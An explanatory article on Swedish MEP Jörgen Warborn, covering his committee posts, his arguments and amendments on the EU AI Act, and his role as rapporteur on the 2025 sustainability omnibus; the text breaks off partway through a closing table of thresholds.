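# Jörgen Warborn and the simplification and delay of the EU AI Act

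## Who Jörgen Warborn is and what the AI Act requires

Jörgen Warborn (born 1969) is a Swedish politician of the centre-right Moderate Party who has sat in the European Parliament since 2019. He argues that EU rules on subjects from sustainability reporting to artificial intelligence cost businesses too much. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most duties were due to start in stages up to August 2027. In 2025 and 2026 the EU institutions reopened the law and postponed part of it.

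Warborn led neither the negotiations on the original Act nor those on its amendment, so it matters which offices he actually held.

### From Varberg to Brussels

Warborn came to politics from business. He started his first company at 17 and went on to run several small ones, mainly in IT and marketing, according to *Jörgen WARBORN*, a profile by the European People's Party (EPP) Group, the centre-right group he belongs to in the European Parliament. In 1994 he led the Yes campaign in his home county of Halland for the referendum in which Swedes voted to join the EU. He became mayor of Varberg, a municipality on Sweden's west coast, after the 2010 election.

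He sat in the Riksdag, Sweden's national parliament, from 29 September 2014 to 1 July 2019, according to his official record there, Sveriges riksdag's *Jörgen Warborn (Mod)*. For most of that time he was a deputy on committees for industry, taxation, social insurance and finance. In October 2015 he questioned ministers about copyright, film policy and export support for creative firms, and asked the prime minister what a promised innovation council had achieved. The record also includes a motion from that month titled *Regelförenklingar* ("rule simplifications"), which his party colleague Lars Hjälmered led. The Riksdag rejected all five of its demands. Simplifying rules for business was therefore on his party's agenda, and on his own record, years before the EU had an AI law.

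Two other posts tie Warborn to small business. He has chaired the Moderates' business council since 2016, and on 3 September 2024 he became president of SME Europe, the EPP's organisation for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), where he had been vice-president. In EU law an SME has fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet. SME Europe (2024) quoted his promise to support such firms by "cutting red tape". He was still president when he opened the organisation's forum in Parliament in January 2026, as SME Europe (2026) reported. His presidencies of SME Europe and a sister network, SME Global, later figured in a complaint about potential conflicts of interest. The Bloom Association, the campaign group behind the complaint, describes it in *#EPPgate*. The EPP Group had already called such claims unfounded in *EPP-Fractie verwerpt ongegronde beschuldigingen van belangenverstrengeling*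 (2025).

### His committee seats

The European Parliament's committees do most of the detailed work on EU laws. Warborn is a full member of the Committee on International Trade (INTA). Parliament's Stockholm office lists him as a substitute on three others: industry, research and energy (ITRE), legal affairs (JURI), and employment and social affairs (EMPL). The EPP Group listed the same positions in July 2026. Parliament fills committee seats for half a term and is due to fill them again in January 2027.

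He is also the EPP's coordinator in INTA, after serving as vice-coordinator in the previous term. A coordinator leads the group's members on a committee and negotiates with the other groups over which of them will handle each piece of legislation. The post gives him real influence on trade because the EPP is the largest group in Parliament. INTA has 43 members, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve numerical composition of committees and delegations*. The post gives him no formal say over the AI Act, which is handled mainly by the internal market committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee. Arba Kokalari is the Moderate with a full seat on IMCO.

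A substitute can attend and speak at committee meetings, and he can vote when a full member of his own group is absent. An interpretation that Parliament attached to its rules in 2012 also lets him vote temporarily when a full member's seat falls vacant (European Parliament, *EP Rules of Procedure, Rule 187(1)*). Most importantly, he can become rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position on a proposal and leads its negotiations. The encyclopedia entry *Committees of the European Parliament* confirms that committees choose rapporteurs from permanent substitutes as well as full members.

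Warborn has used these powers. As a substitute on the transport committee in the previous term, he was rapporteur for a law to cut emissions from shipping. In 2025 he became the legal affairs committee's rapporteur for the sustainability omnibus. In 2026 he also used his place on that committee to press Valdis Dombrovskis, the European Commissioner in charge of simplification, for a "one-in, two-out" rule. Accountancy Europe's *SME update* (2026) reports that Dombrovskis rejected the idea, saying that the Commission's targeted approach gave more ambitious and flexible relief.

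Earlier, from 2020 to 2022, Warborn was a substitute on Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, which studied AI and made recommendations but had no power to write law. Parltrack's *10 Shadow opinions of Jörgen WARBORN* also includes a committee opinion on the Commission's AI Act proposal. A shadow rapporteur follows a text for a political group that does not hold the rapporteur's post, and an opinion is one committee's advice to the committee in charge. Warborn therefore had a secondary part in making the Act.

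### What the Act requires

The Act regulates uses of AI more than the technology itself. The same statistical method can carry almost no duties in a spam filter but many in a tool that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* uses hiring to explain the reasoning: it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether it treated somebody unfairly.

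At the top are practices that the Act bans outright. The 2024 text had eight, among them:

- manipulating people in harmful ways or exploiting their vulnerabilities;
- social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- scraping the internet or security cameras for faces to build recognition databases;
- reading emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes;
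- real-time facial recognition by police in public places, outside a few narrow exceptions.

The AI omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, added a ninth ban. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it takes effect in December 2026.

The next category is high-risk AI systems, which are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as exam scoring, hiring and credit scoring. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product, provided that the product needs an outside safety check. An Annex III system is exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles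 people.

Transparency duties apply to a wider group. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that computers can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. According to the Commission, most AI systems fall outside all these groups, and the Act imposes hardly any new duties on them.

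The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, like the models behind the main chatbots. A provider must document how it built and tested its model, give technical information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

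The maximum fines depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Engaging in a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is generally the higher of the two figures for a large company, but the lower for an SME fined by national authorities. An SME with a turnover of €2 million that broke the high-risk rules would therefore face at most €60,000 rather than €15 million.

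### The original timetable

The 2024 text set these dates:

- **1 August 2024:** the Act entered into force, but almost none of its duties applied yet.
- **2 February 2025:** the bans began, along with a duty on companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for new general-purpose models began. Member states had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and have rules on penalties in place.
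- **2 February 2026:** the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the rest was to apply, including the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III and the transparency duties. The Commission also gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2027:** the duties for high-risk systems in regulated products were to begin. General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 had to comply by this date too.
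- **2 August 2030:** high-risk systems already in use by public authorities had to comply.

The AI omnibus has since moved the dates for high-risk systems. The August 2026 date mattered most to ordinary software firms, and the plan for it depended on harmonised standards.

These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Act's own requirements, such as "sufficiently representative" training data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, are too general for an engineer to test software against. A standard is supposed to turn them into procedures and measurements. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

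Standards are voluntary, and the duties apply with or without them. A company with no standard to follow has to work out for itself what the law requires and defend its reading to a regulator. Delays in the standards hurt small companies more, because they may not have the lawyers and engineers that a large company can pay to do this work. The Commission had asked for the AI standards by the end of April 2025, which would have left companies 15 months to apply them, but the standards bodies missed that deadline.

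### A worked example: software that screens CVs

Take a firm with 20 employees that sells software for ranking job applications. Recruitment is in Annex III, and ranking candidates from their personal data is profiling, so the firm cannot use the exit for narrow tasks. To put a new product on the market from 2 August 2026 under the original timetable, it would have had to do the following by that date:

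1. Set up a process to find and reduce risks, such as the software ranking women lower because past employers hired mostly men.
2. Check that the training and test data are relevant and representative, and look for biases in them.
3. Write technical documentation on how the system works and how the firm tested it. An SME may use a simplified form.
4. Build the software so that it logs its own operation, reaches an appropriate level of accuracy and security, and lets a human recruiter understand and overrule the ranking.
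5. Write instructions that tell employers what the system can do and where it is likely to fail.
6. Run a quality management system, in proportion to the firm's size, that covers all this work.
7. Assess the product against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.
8. Prepare to monitor the product after sale and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

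The firm could do the assessment in step 7 itself, without an outside inspector. Employers who bought the software would also have had duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it and telling applicants that it was in use.

The Act also had a large exemption for older products. If the firm had put its software on the market before 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would have applied only once it significantly changed the design. The exemption could have lasted years for a company that seldom redesigns its product, but would have been of little use to one that rebuilds its software every few months.

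A careful developer would partly do most of the work on this list anyway. The Act adds the duty to do all of it, write it down and be able to prove it. Fines for a firm this size are capped at a few per cent of turnover, so the main cost would probably have been staff time, or lost sales if an authority ordered the product off the market.

### How the EU changes a law

The EU amends a law by the same procedure it uses to pass one. The Commission proposes the changes, normally with an impact assessment, which is its study of the costs, benefits and alternatives. In Parliament the proposal goes to one or more committees, and each committee in charge appoints a rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts changes, other members propose their own, and the committee votes on the result. Parliament's negotiating position then goes to the plenary, the full assembly, which can vote on it. Meanwhile the Council,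 which represents the member states' governments, settles its own position.

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet the Commission in a trilogue to agree on one text. The plenary and the Council must both approve that text before it becomes law. Members outside the negotiating team can still table amendments, persuade their own group and vote, but the rapporteurs do the negotiating. The rapporteurs on the AI omnibus were Kokalari and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal.

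An omnibus is a single proposal that amends several existing laws. It goes through the same steps as other proposals, but bundling lets the Commission present many cuts as one programme and lets negotiators trade a concession in one law for a gain in another. The sustainability omnibus of February 2025 dealt with corporate reporting and companies' duty to check their supply chains. The AI omnibus was part of a wider digital package the Commission proposed in November 2025.

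A stop-the-clock measure postpones the date on which duties already in law begin to apply. In its pure form it does not change the duties, so it is easier to agree on quickly than a rewrite. It must pass every legislative stage and be published in the Official Journal before the old date. Until it is published, companies have to prepare for a deadline that may change.

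## Warborn's argument for lighter AI rules

Warborn gave his fullest account of the AI Act while it was still a proposal, in an interview with Swedish Enterprise, Sweden's main employers' organisation. The interview is undated, but its introduction describes the proposal as under debate in both the Council and Parliament. It most likely took place between the Commission's text of April 2021 and the Council's version of December 2022, as dated by the legal publisher Chambers. Warborn was talking to a friendly audience, as Swedish Enterprise (2021) called for a far-reaching revision of the proposal in June 2021.

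Warborn described himself as a technology optimist and thought that public debate focused too much on the risks of AI. His main objection was that the rules would make AI more expensive to build in Europe, so companies elsewhere would build it instead and the EU would lose both growth and control. He said he was "not convinced that we need a technology-specific AI directive at all", because it was already illegal to harm people intentionally, to discriminate or to invade their privacy. If there had to be such a law, he wanted it to concentrate on high-risk uses, mean the same thing in every member state, and be simple enough for a firm that could not afford consultants. He also wanted authorities to help companies comply rather than fining them afterwards.

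The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, so a start-up that moves from Stockholm to San Francisco must still comply if it wants European customers. By moving, it gains a large home market without these duties, where it can grow first and deal with EU law later. That could tempt a young consumer software company, but it would do little for a firm that sells to European hospitals.

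### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law forbids the harms Warborn listed, but they can be very hard to prove. Under EU equality law, a rejected applicant who suspects that the CV-ranking software discriminated by sex must present facts that suggest it before the employer has to disprove it. But she has only a rejection email, and cannot see the other candidates, the ranking or the training data. The Act's logging and documentation duties create a record that a regulator can inspect, and the developer must check for bias before selling the product.

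Data protection law closes part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that computers make alone and that seriously affect people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read that rule broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it confirmed that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. Both rulings came after the interview and strengthen Warborn's position.

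They still leave much uncovered. The GDPR's main duties fall on the organisation using the personal data, here the employer, and much less on the company that designed the software. A right to an explanation also helps only people who know that software was used to assess them and who ask for one.

The argument also relies on existing law, so it gets weaker if the EU relaxes that law too. In Swedish Enterprise's *Simplify the GDPR and the AI-act for a strong Europe* (2025), two of the organisation's lawyers asked for looser privacy rules as well as looser AI rules. Warborn did not sign that article.

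### What compliance costs a small firm

Warborn's claim about small firms is easier to defend. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a firm has to write the documentation and set up the procedures whether it has ten customers or ten thousand.

The best-known cost figures come from the Commission's own 2021 impact assessment. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, it estimated roughly €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance, which together make up 5% to 9% of the system's value. The study behind the assessment gave a much larger figure for a company that had to build a quality management system from scratch. That would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year afterwards. For a firm with €2 million in revenue, the yearly cost alone would be over 3% of that.

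The cost of compliance depends heavily on what a firm already has in place. A medical device maker has had a quality system for years, while a 20-person recruitment software company probably has not. The estimates are also forecasts rather than records of actual spending, and they were made before the final Act let small firms scale their quality systems to their size.

Some later evidence concerns a cheaper duty, the one on staff knowledge of AI. This duty covered every company that supplied or used AI, whatever the level of risk (European Parliament, 2026), and was the kind of blanket obligation Warborn had argued against. In March 2026 the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) cited data showing that the duty particularly burdened smaller enterprises. That text was a negotiating position in favour of cutting the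 duty, so it is weaker evidence than an independent survey.

### The 95 amendments

Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 95 amendments to the AI Act under his name, in two batches.

The first 32 appear to have been tabled in the Transport Committee, where he was a substitute. Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists amendments with neighbouring numbers as tabled there in May 2022. The committee adopted its opinion on the Act that July by 37 votes to 4, with one abstention, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Josianne Cutajar's report for opinion adopted by European Parliament* (2022).

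The other 63 amendments went to the two lead committees, IMCO and civil liberties. Two more Swedish Moderates signed the same texts, as Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *63 Amendments of Tomas TOBÉ related to 2021/0106(COD)* show. It is unclear from the lists which of the three wrote what. Several of the 63 repeat the transport batch, so there were fewer than 95 separate ideas. Agence Europe put the total in the two lead committees at about 3,000 amendments.

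One group of amendments concerned the definition of AI. The Commission had defined an AI system as software built with any technique on a list that included ordinary statistical methods, so a sales forecast in a spreadsheet might have qualified. The three Moderates proposed requiring that a system "infers" how to achieve its objectives, and removing statistics, search and optimisation from the list. The final Act makes inference central to its definition and has no list of techniques. The Moderates can take little credit for this, because their wording closely follows a compromise that Slovenia circulated in November 2021, when it chaired the Council.

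The Moderates lost on hiring. The Commission's proposal treated software that screens or filters job applications as high-risk. Their amendment covered only systems that "make final decisions" on recruitment. A CV-ranking firm would have escaped every high-risk duty as long as a human recruiter made the last choice. But if 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has in practice rejected the other 480. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is also weakest where a human formally decides, so these applicants would have had little protection from either law. The final Act lists filtering applications as high-risk. Its exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks moves slightly towards the Moderates' position but does not cover ranking people.

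They also wanted to exempt AI that sector-specific law already covered, such as AI in machinery. The 2024 Act did not include this exemption, but it let manufacturers include the AI paperwork in their existing safety procedures. The idea came back in 2026, when Kokalari was one of the two rapporteurs named in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026). A negotiating paper by the Council of the EU (2026) describes Parliament's proposal to move all the sectoral laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products covered by Section B laws, so lawmakers have to write them into each sector's own rules.

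The amendment on fines did less for small firms than it seemed to. It cut the maximum for most breaches from 4% of worldwide turnover to 1%, but a fixed sum of at least €1 million still applied if it was higher. The maximum fine for a firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore have been at least €1 million. The final Act has a higher percentage, but limits the fine for such a firm to €60,000.

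Other requests had mixed results:

| Request in 2022 | The 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Exempt AI developed and used only for research | Has the exemption in almost the same words, limited to scientific research |
| Keep the cost of outside inspections down for SMEs | Has a very similar sentence, for micro and small firms only |
| Remove the EU database of high-risk systems | Keeps the database |
| End the Commission's power to add high-risk uses by itself | Keeps the power |
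| Start fines 24 months after entry into force, not 12 | Starts most fines after 12 months |
| Lift the ban on live biometric identification by police and treat it as high-risk | Keeps the ban, with narrow exceptions |

The request on police surveillance would have let police use live facial recognition in public places under the rules for high-risk systems. This had nothing to do with small businesses' costs. EUbusiness (2023) reported that Parliament's position of June 2023 instead upheld protection against live facial recognition in public.

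Parliament adopted that position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. It approved the final Act in March 2024 by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* counts 153 EPP members in favour, one against, four abstaining and 20 who did not vote. These totals do not show how Warborn himself voted, though a vote in favour in 2024 would have been normal for a member of his group.

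### "One in, two out"

Warborn's complaint about the AI Act reflects a general view of EU law that he explained in a plenary debate on 23 October 2024, in a speech reproduced by the German party Partei des Fortschritts. He said that Europe had been falling behind other economies for 15 years and that reducing the regulatory burden was one of the most important remedies. He thanked the Commission for its "one in, one out" principle but argued that it only preserved the status quo. The EPP wanted "one in, two out", as it had promised in its election manifesto.

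Both rules apply to the cost of laws, not their number. If a new law costs companies €100 million a year, the Commission must remove €100 million of existing costs under "one in, one out", which leaves the total unchanged. Under "one in, two out" it must remove €200 million, so the total falls by €100 million.

Because the required cut grows with the amount of new regulation, a Commission that proposed nothing new would not have to cut anything. The rule also leaves out benefits. A safety law that costs €100 million and prevents €500 million of damage triggers the same €200 million cut as an equally expensive law that achieves nothing, and the Commission might have to remove something useful to make that cut.

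His second demand was that every proposal have a full impact assessment approved by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the body that checks the quality of the Commission's assessments. Without an assessment, there is no cost figure to offset. Warborn said the EPP would "veto" any proposal that lacked one, but the EPP has no formal veto and needs the votes of other groups to reject anything. The sustainability omnibus, which Warborn steered through Parliament a year later, came without an impact assessment.

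The AI Act did have an impact assessment, but it covered only the Commission's original proposal. Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so the 2021 assessment did not estimate the cost of those duties. Warborn's demand, as he put it in the speech, would not have covered these additions, because it applied to Commission proposals.

### The seminar of September 2025

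On 23 September 2025, Warborn and SME Europe hosted a breakfast seminar in Parliament on technology rules. According to SME Europe's *From Red Tape to Growth*, he said that regulation must target real problems and not impose restrictions in advance. He also recalled how early incentives had made computers widely accessible in Sweden and helped create a generation of entrepreneurs. In the 1990s the Swedish government offered tax incentives for workplace PC schemes and invested millions in high-speed internet (Euronews, 2026). That history supports only part of his case, because neither measure involved cutting rules.

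The seminar's main figures came from Martin Thelle of the Danish consultancy Implement Consulting. Thelle said that generative AI could add up to €1.4 trillion to the EU's GDP, including €275 billion in the public sector, and that complex regulation could cut AI's productivity gains by over 30%. SME Europe did not name a sponsor for either figure in its account of the seminar. Google commissioned the Implement research that produced the €1.4 trillion estimate, and it has an interest in the result because it sells AI across Europe and has to comply with the Act. That does not make the estimate wrong, but it is the top of a range. The 30% figure refers to complex regulation in general, and neither figure shows how much the AI Act itself would reduce growth.

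At the same event, Mignon Lebon, from the Dutch government's representation to the EU, took the opposing view. She argued that regulation can be a strength because it gives companies legal certainty, makes systems work together and lets member states pool resources. Much of this is close to what Warborn had asked for in the earlier interview, where he called the size of the internal market Europe's greatest strength for digitalisation and wanted predictable rules, interpreted the same way everywhere. An EU law is the obvious way to get such rules. Without one, national governments could write their own AI rules, and a start-up might have to follow 27 different sets.

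Still, a law gives certainty only if companies can tell what it requires, which is hard while the technical standards are missing. Maria Ramstedt of Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, warned at the seminar that combining the Act's high-risk duties with sectoral law could create uncertainty. Ericsson is a large company with many lawyers, so small firms are not the only ones concerned about overlapping rules.

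### The Better Law-Making report

As rapporteur for Parliament's report on better law-making, Warborn had a chance to turn his general view into a position of the whole Parliament. Parliament adopted the report on 10 March 2026 by 493 votes to 92, with 44 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. The report is a non-binding resolution that asks the Commission to act.

The adopted text, the European Parliament's *European Union regulatory fitness and subsidiarity and proportionality* (2026), is milder than the speech. In it, Parliament calls "one in, one out" inadequate and asks for a "more ambitious overarching approach" that would bring a net reduction in costs, but does not use the phrase "one in, two out". Parliament also warns against "mechanical or mathematical decisions to repeal legislation", which is what critics fear from a fixed ratio, and wants the Commission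 to count the cost of not legislating.

The resolution is firmer on impact assessments. Parliament strongly regretted that the Commission was increasingly failing to carry them out, and asked for a cost-benefit analysis of every major initiative. It replaced the threatened veto with a request to be told of any negative opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board in time to decide whether to proceed. Parliament also said that repealing existing law needs as thorough an assessment as new law does, which would make it harder to cut rules quickly.

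The European Commission answered in July 2026 in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, restating its targets of cutting recurring administrative costs by 25%, and by 35% for SMEs. It said that its 2025 proposals would save companies €15.25 billion and add €240 million in new costs. That is about €64 saved for every €1 added, whereas "one in, two out" would have required only €480 million of savings that year. The difference helps to explain why Dombrovskis had turned the rule down when Warborn pressed for it. The rule would matter more in a year when the Commission had no simplification programme. The savings are estimates for proposals, which Parliament and the Council may change.

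The Commission conceded little on assessments. It said it would decide case by case which impacts to study in depth, and that it repeals laws only when it finds them obsolete on objective grounds, which it promised to explain. It also noted that Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments when they see a need. It did not mention "one in, two out" in its reply.

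### Severe risks from advanced AI

Warborn has made no known statement on severe risks from advanced AI. He told Swedish Enterprise that the law should prevent "serious risks", but the harms he named were intentional injury, discrimination and breaches of privacy. None of his 95 amendments deals with people losing control of a powerful system or using one to build weapons, although the Commission's original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models to amend. None of his plenary contributions between October 2024 and December 2025 was about AI. When he has written about AI and safety, he has presented AI as a way to improve safety. In Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2022/2023(INI)*, he called AI safety features in vehicles the most important tool for reducing road deaths.

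The omission matters because he prefers rules that respond to real problems over restrictions imposed in advance. That approach can work for a faulty hiring tool, because someone can complain, a court or regulator can intervene, and the company can pay compensation and fix the product. It works much less well for a harm so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. The Act's duties for the most powerful models are based on that concern, and Warborn has not said whether he thinks those duties are justified.

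## The sustainability omnibus of 2025

In March 2025 Warborn became Parliament's rapporteur on the sustainability omnibus, which gave him a direct role in cutting rules, as Table.Media's *Omnibus sustainability* (2025) reported on 19 March. In a parliamentary debate on 10 March, which Partei des Fortschritts reproduces, he had called the package a good first step that did not go far enough. He added that it did not matter whether people called it deregulation or simplification, as long as costs for businesses came down.

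### What the two laws demanded

The omnibus mainly concerned two directives, EU laws that each member state has to write into its own law. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) makes companies publish an audited account of how they affect people and the environment, and of how social and environmental problems affect them. Before the omnibus, it covered SMEs listed on a stock exchange and all large companies, meaning those that exceeded at least two of three thresholds: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets.

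The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) applies to much bigger companies. They have to find and prevent or stop harm, such as forced labour or pollution, in their own business and in their supply chains. Under the original text, a clothing chain would have had to consider the farm that grew its cotton as well as the factory that sewed its shirts. It would also have needed a plan to align its business with the EU's climate goals, and people it harmed could have sued it under a common EU liability rule.

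Most small firms had no direct duties under either law. But large companies that must report on their suppliers send them questionnaires, so a parts maker with 30 staff and ten big customers may get ten different ones. This indirect burden is the main link between the package and the small firms Warborn speaks for.

### The delay

The Commission presented the package on 26 February 2025 as two proposals, one to postpone the duties and one to cut them. It split them because thousands of companies were about to start collecting data for reports that the Commission no longer wanted from them, and rewriting the duties would take most of a year.

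The Council endorsed the stop-the-clock directive on 26 March. On 1 April Parliament voted by 427 to 221, with 14 abstentions, to use its urgent procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence*. Two days later it approved the postponement by 531 votes to 69, with 17 abstentions. Votes against fell by more than two thirds, so many members who had opposed the urgent procedure were presumably willing to accept the delay.

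The European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence* (2025) gives the new dates. Large companies that had not yet begun to report got two more years and would publish their first reports in 2028. Listed SMEs would follow a year later. Member states got an extra year, until July 2027, to write the due diligence rules into national law. The biggest companies, with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, would have to comply from 2028.

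The delay did not change the duties, but it made the later cuts harder to reject. The EPP told companies they could pause collecting data for requirements it hoped to abolish by the end of the year. A company that took this advice would have been unprepared if Parliament had then kept the old rules.

### Warborn's draft

His own text on the cuts is dated 26 May 2025, and the EPP presented it on 12 June. It contained 82 amendments, according to Agence Europe's *‘Omnibus’*. The most important one changed which companies the laws would cover. The Commission wanted sustainability reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and either €50 million in turnover or €25 million in assets. Warborn proposed thresholds of 3,000 employees and €450 million in turnover for both reporting and due diligence.

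He proposed that companies still covered by the due diligence law first map the general risks in their supply chains. They would have to look closer only where they found a risk, and then only at their direct business partners. He also wanted to remove the duty to have a climate plan, so that companies would report on a plan only if they had one.

The Commission had wanted a more flexible date for new auditing standards, but *Draft report on the proposal for a directive of the European Parliament* (Warborn, 2025) kept the October 2026 deadline so that companies would know what to expect.

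In the EPP Group's *Simplify Europe’s sustainability agenda without weakening it* (2025), Warborn said that the goal was "to simplify, not weaken" the EU's sustainability rules. He was blunter a month later in an interview with Coolset, which sells sustainability reporting software. He said he did not mind the word deregulation because "it's about cutting costs". Asked about the threshold, he answered that "this is not science", listed several possible numbers from 250 to 10,000 employees, and then said, "I have found it. It's 3,000." Coolset's *Jörgen Warborn (EPP) on the Omnibus Proposal* (2025) gives no calculation for this figure.

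The higher threshold is hard to defend as help for small firms, because the Commission's threshold of 1,000 employees already excluded every SME. Warborn's version would have directly benefited companies with between 1,000 and 3,000 employees, and those with more than 3,000 employees but a turnover below €450 million. Small suppliers would have gained indirectly, since fewer customers would have had a legal reason to send them questionnaires. The Commission had also proposed limiting what a reporting company could ask of smaller suppliers, and Warborn extended that protection to companies below his higher threshold.

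### The October deal and its defeat

Warborn negotiated with the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew Europe, the two groups that usually form a majority with the EPP. The three groups reached a deal on 8 October 2025, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Parliament rejects JURI committee proposal to start interinstitutional negotiations on Omnibus I* (2025). Companies with more than 1,000 employees would still have to report. Due diligence would apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, a much higher threshold than in Warborn's draft. In return, the S&D and Renew kept the climate plans, though with a weaker duty to carry them out, and a clause for the EU to review civil liability.

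The legal affairs committee approved the deal on 13 October by 17 votes to 6, with two abstentions (Sustainability Online's *‘Simpler rules for fewer companies’*). Warborn said the vote would give businesses "more predictability" in an unpredictable world (EPP Group's *EPP drives simplification for EU businesses* (2025)). Trilogues with the Council were due to start on 24 October.

A committee's text can serve as Parliament's negotiating position without a full debate in plenary, unless enough members object. On 22 October the whole chamber voted on the committee's mandate. Warborn said he spoke for "a united EPP" and urged colleagues, "not least in S&D and Renew", to vote yes. Parliament rejected the mandate by 318 votes to 309, with 34 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs to vote on simplified sustainability and due diligence rules in November* (2025).

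The three groups held about 400 of the 720 seats, so dozens of their members must have voted no, abstained or stayed away. Reuter (2025) noted in *EU's Omnibus I rejection* that the ballot was secret, which means those members cannot be identified. Warborn's appeal suggests that he expected trouble from the S&D and Renew, but with a secret ballot nobody can check his claim about his own group either. A member could have voted no because the cuts went too far, or because they did not go far enough.

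### The vote of 13 November

Three weeks later Parliament voted on the text amendment by amendment. Warborn's version passed by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions. The majority consisted of the EPP and three groups to its right: the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. Agence Europe's *‘Omnibus’* describes all three as part of the far right.

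The new text went further than the October deal. It raised the reporting threshold from 1,000 to 1,750 employees, with a turnover of €450 million. It dropped the climate plans, as Warborn had wanted in June. It also dropped the promise to look again at civil liability and the common maximum fine, which the October deal had set at 5% of turnover.

Warborn defended the vote. "I tried to have a deal with the platform, it didn't work out," he said, referring to the groups of the centre. He argued that if one majority was not available, he had to find another. He called the result reasonable and said it was a very good day for business.

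Warborn's opponents objected to the content of the text and to his working with the far right. René Repasi, who negotiated for the S&D, called the text "a further diluted version of a once-ambitious sustainability agenda". Pascal Canfin of Renew thought the changes made the due diligence law meaningless. Bas Eickhout, co-president of the Greens, accused the EPP of playing "a dangerous game". Sophie Wilmès, also of Renew, said Parliament would for the first time enter a trilogue with a text that came from an open alliance with the far right.

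Until then, the mainstream groups had mostly kept those parties out of negotiations, an arrangement known as the *cordon sanitaire*. It had already failed on some resolutions and on amendments to the EU's deforestation law in 2024. This time the alliance covered dozens of amendments to a major law and was widely expected. Tobiasz Adam Bocheński of the ECR welcomed "a new realism" in Parliament.

The evidence is mixed on whether Warborn was forced to turn to another majority. He had plainly kept that option open from the start. In the July interview he said that he would work with the S&D, Renew and the Greens but would seek a different majority if they showed no flexibility, and he hinted that it could lie to the right of the EPP. The centre groups therefore knew when they negotiated in October that he had an alternative. But he also made a deal with two of them and asked the plenary to support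 it.

After the defeat, neither side stuck to that deal. The S&D, Renew and the Greens asked for lower due diligence thresholds than the October text contained. Warborn moved the other way. The November text dropped the climate plans and raised the reporting threshold, although he had accepted the plans and a lower threshold in October. His explanation that the centre had failed him is fair for 22 October, but it doesn't explain these changes. His opponents also complained that he had not followed up on their last attempts to find an agreement.

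### What became law

Parliament and the Council settled the final text in December 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 December, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026). The reporting threshold went back down to 1,000 employees, as the Council had wanted. BusinessNow.mt gives the final figures for both laws.

| Stage | Sustainability reporting | Due diligence |
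|---|---|---|
| Law before the omnibus | Large companies and listed SMEs | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover, once fully in force |
| Commission, February 2025 | Over 1,000 employees, and €50 million turnover or €25 million in assets | No change |
| Warborn's draft, June 2025 | Over 3,000 employees and €450 million | Over 3,000 employees and €450 million |
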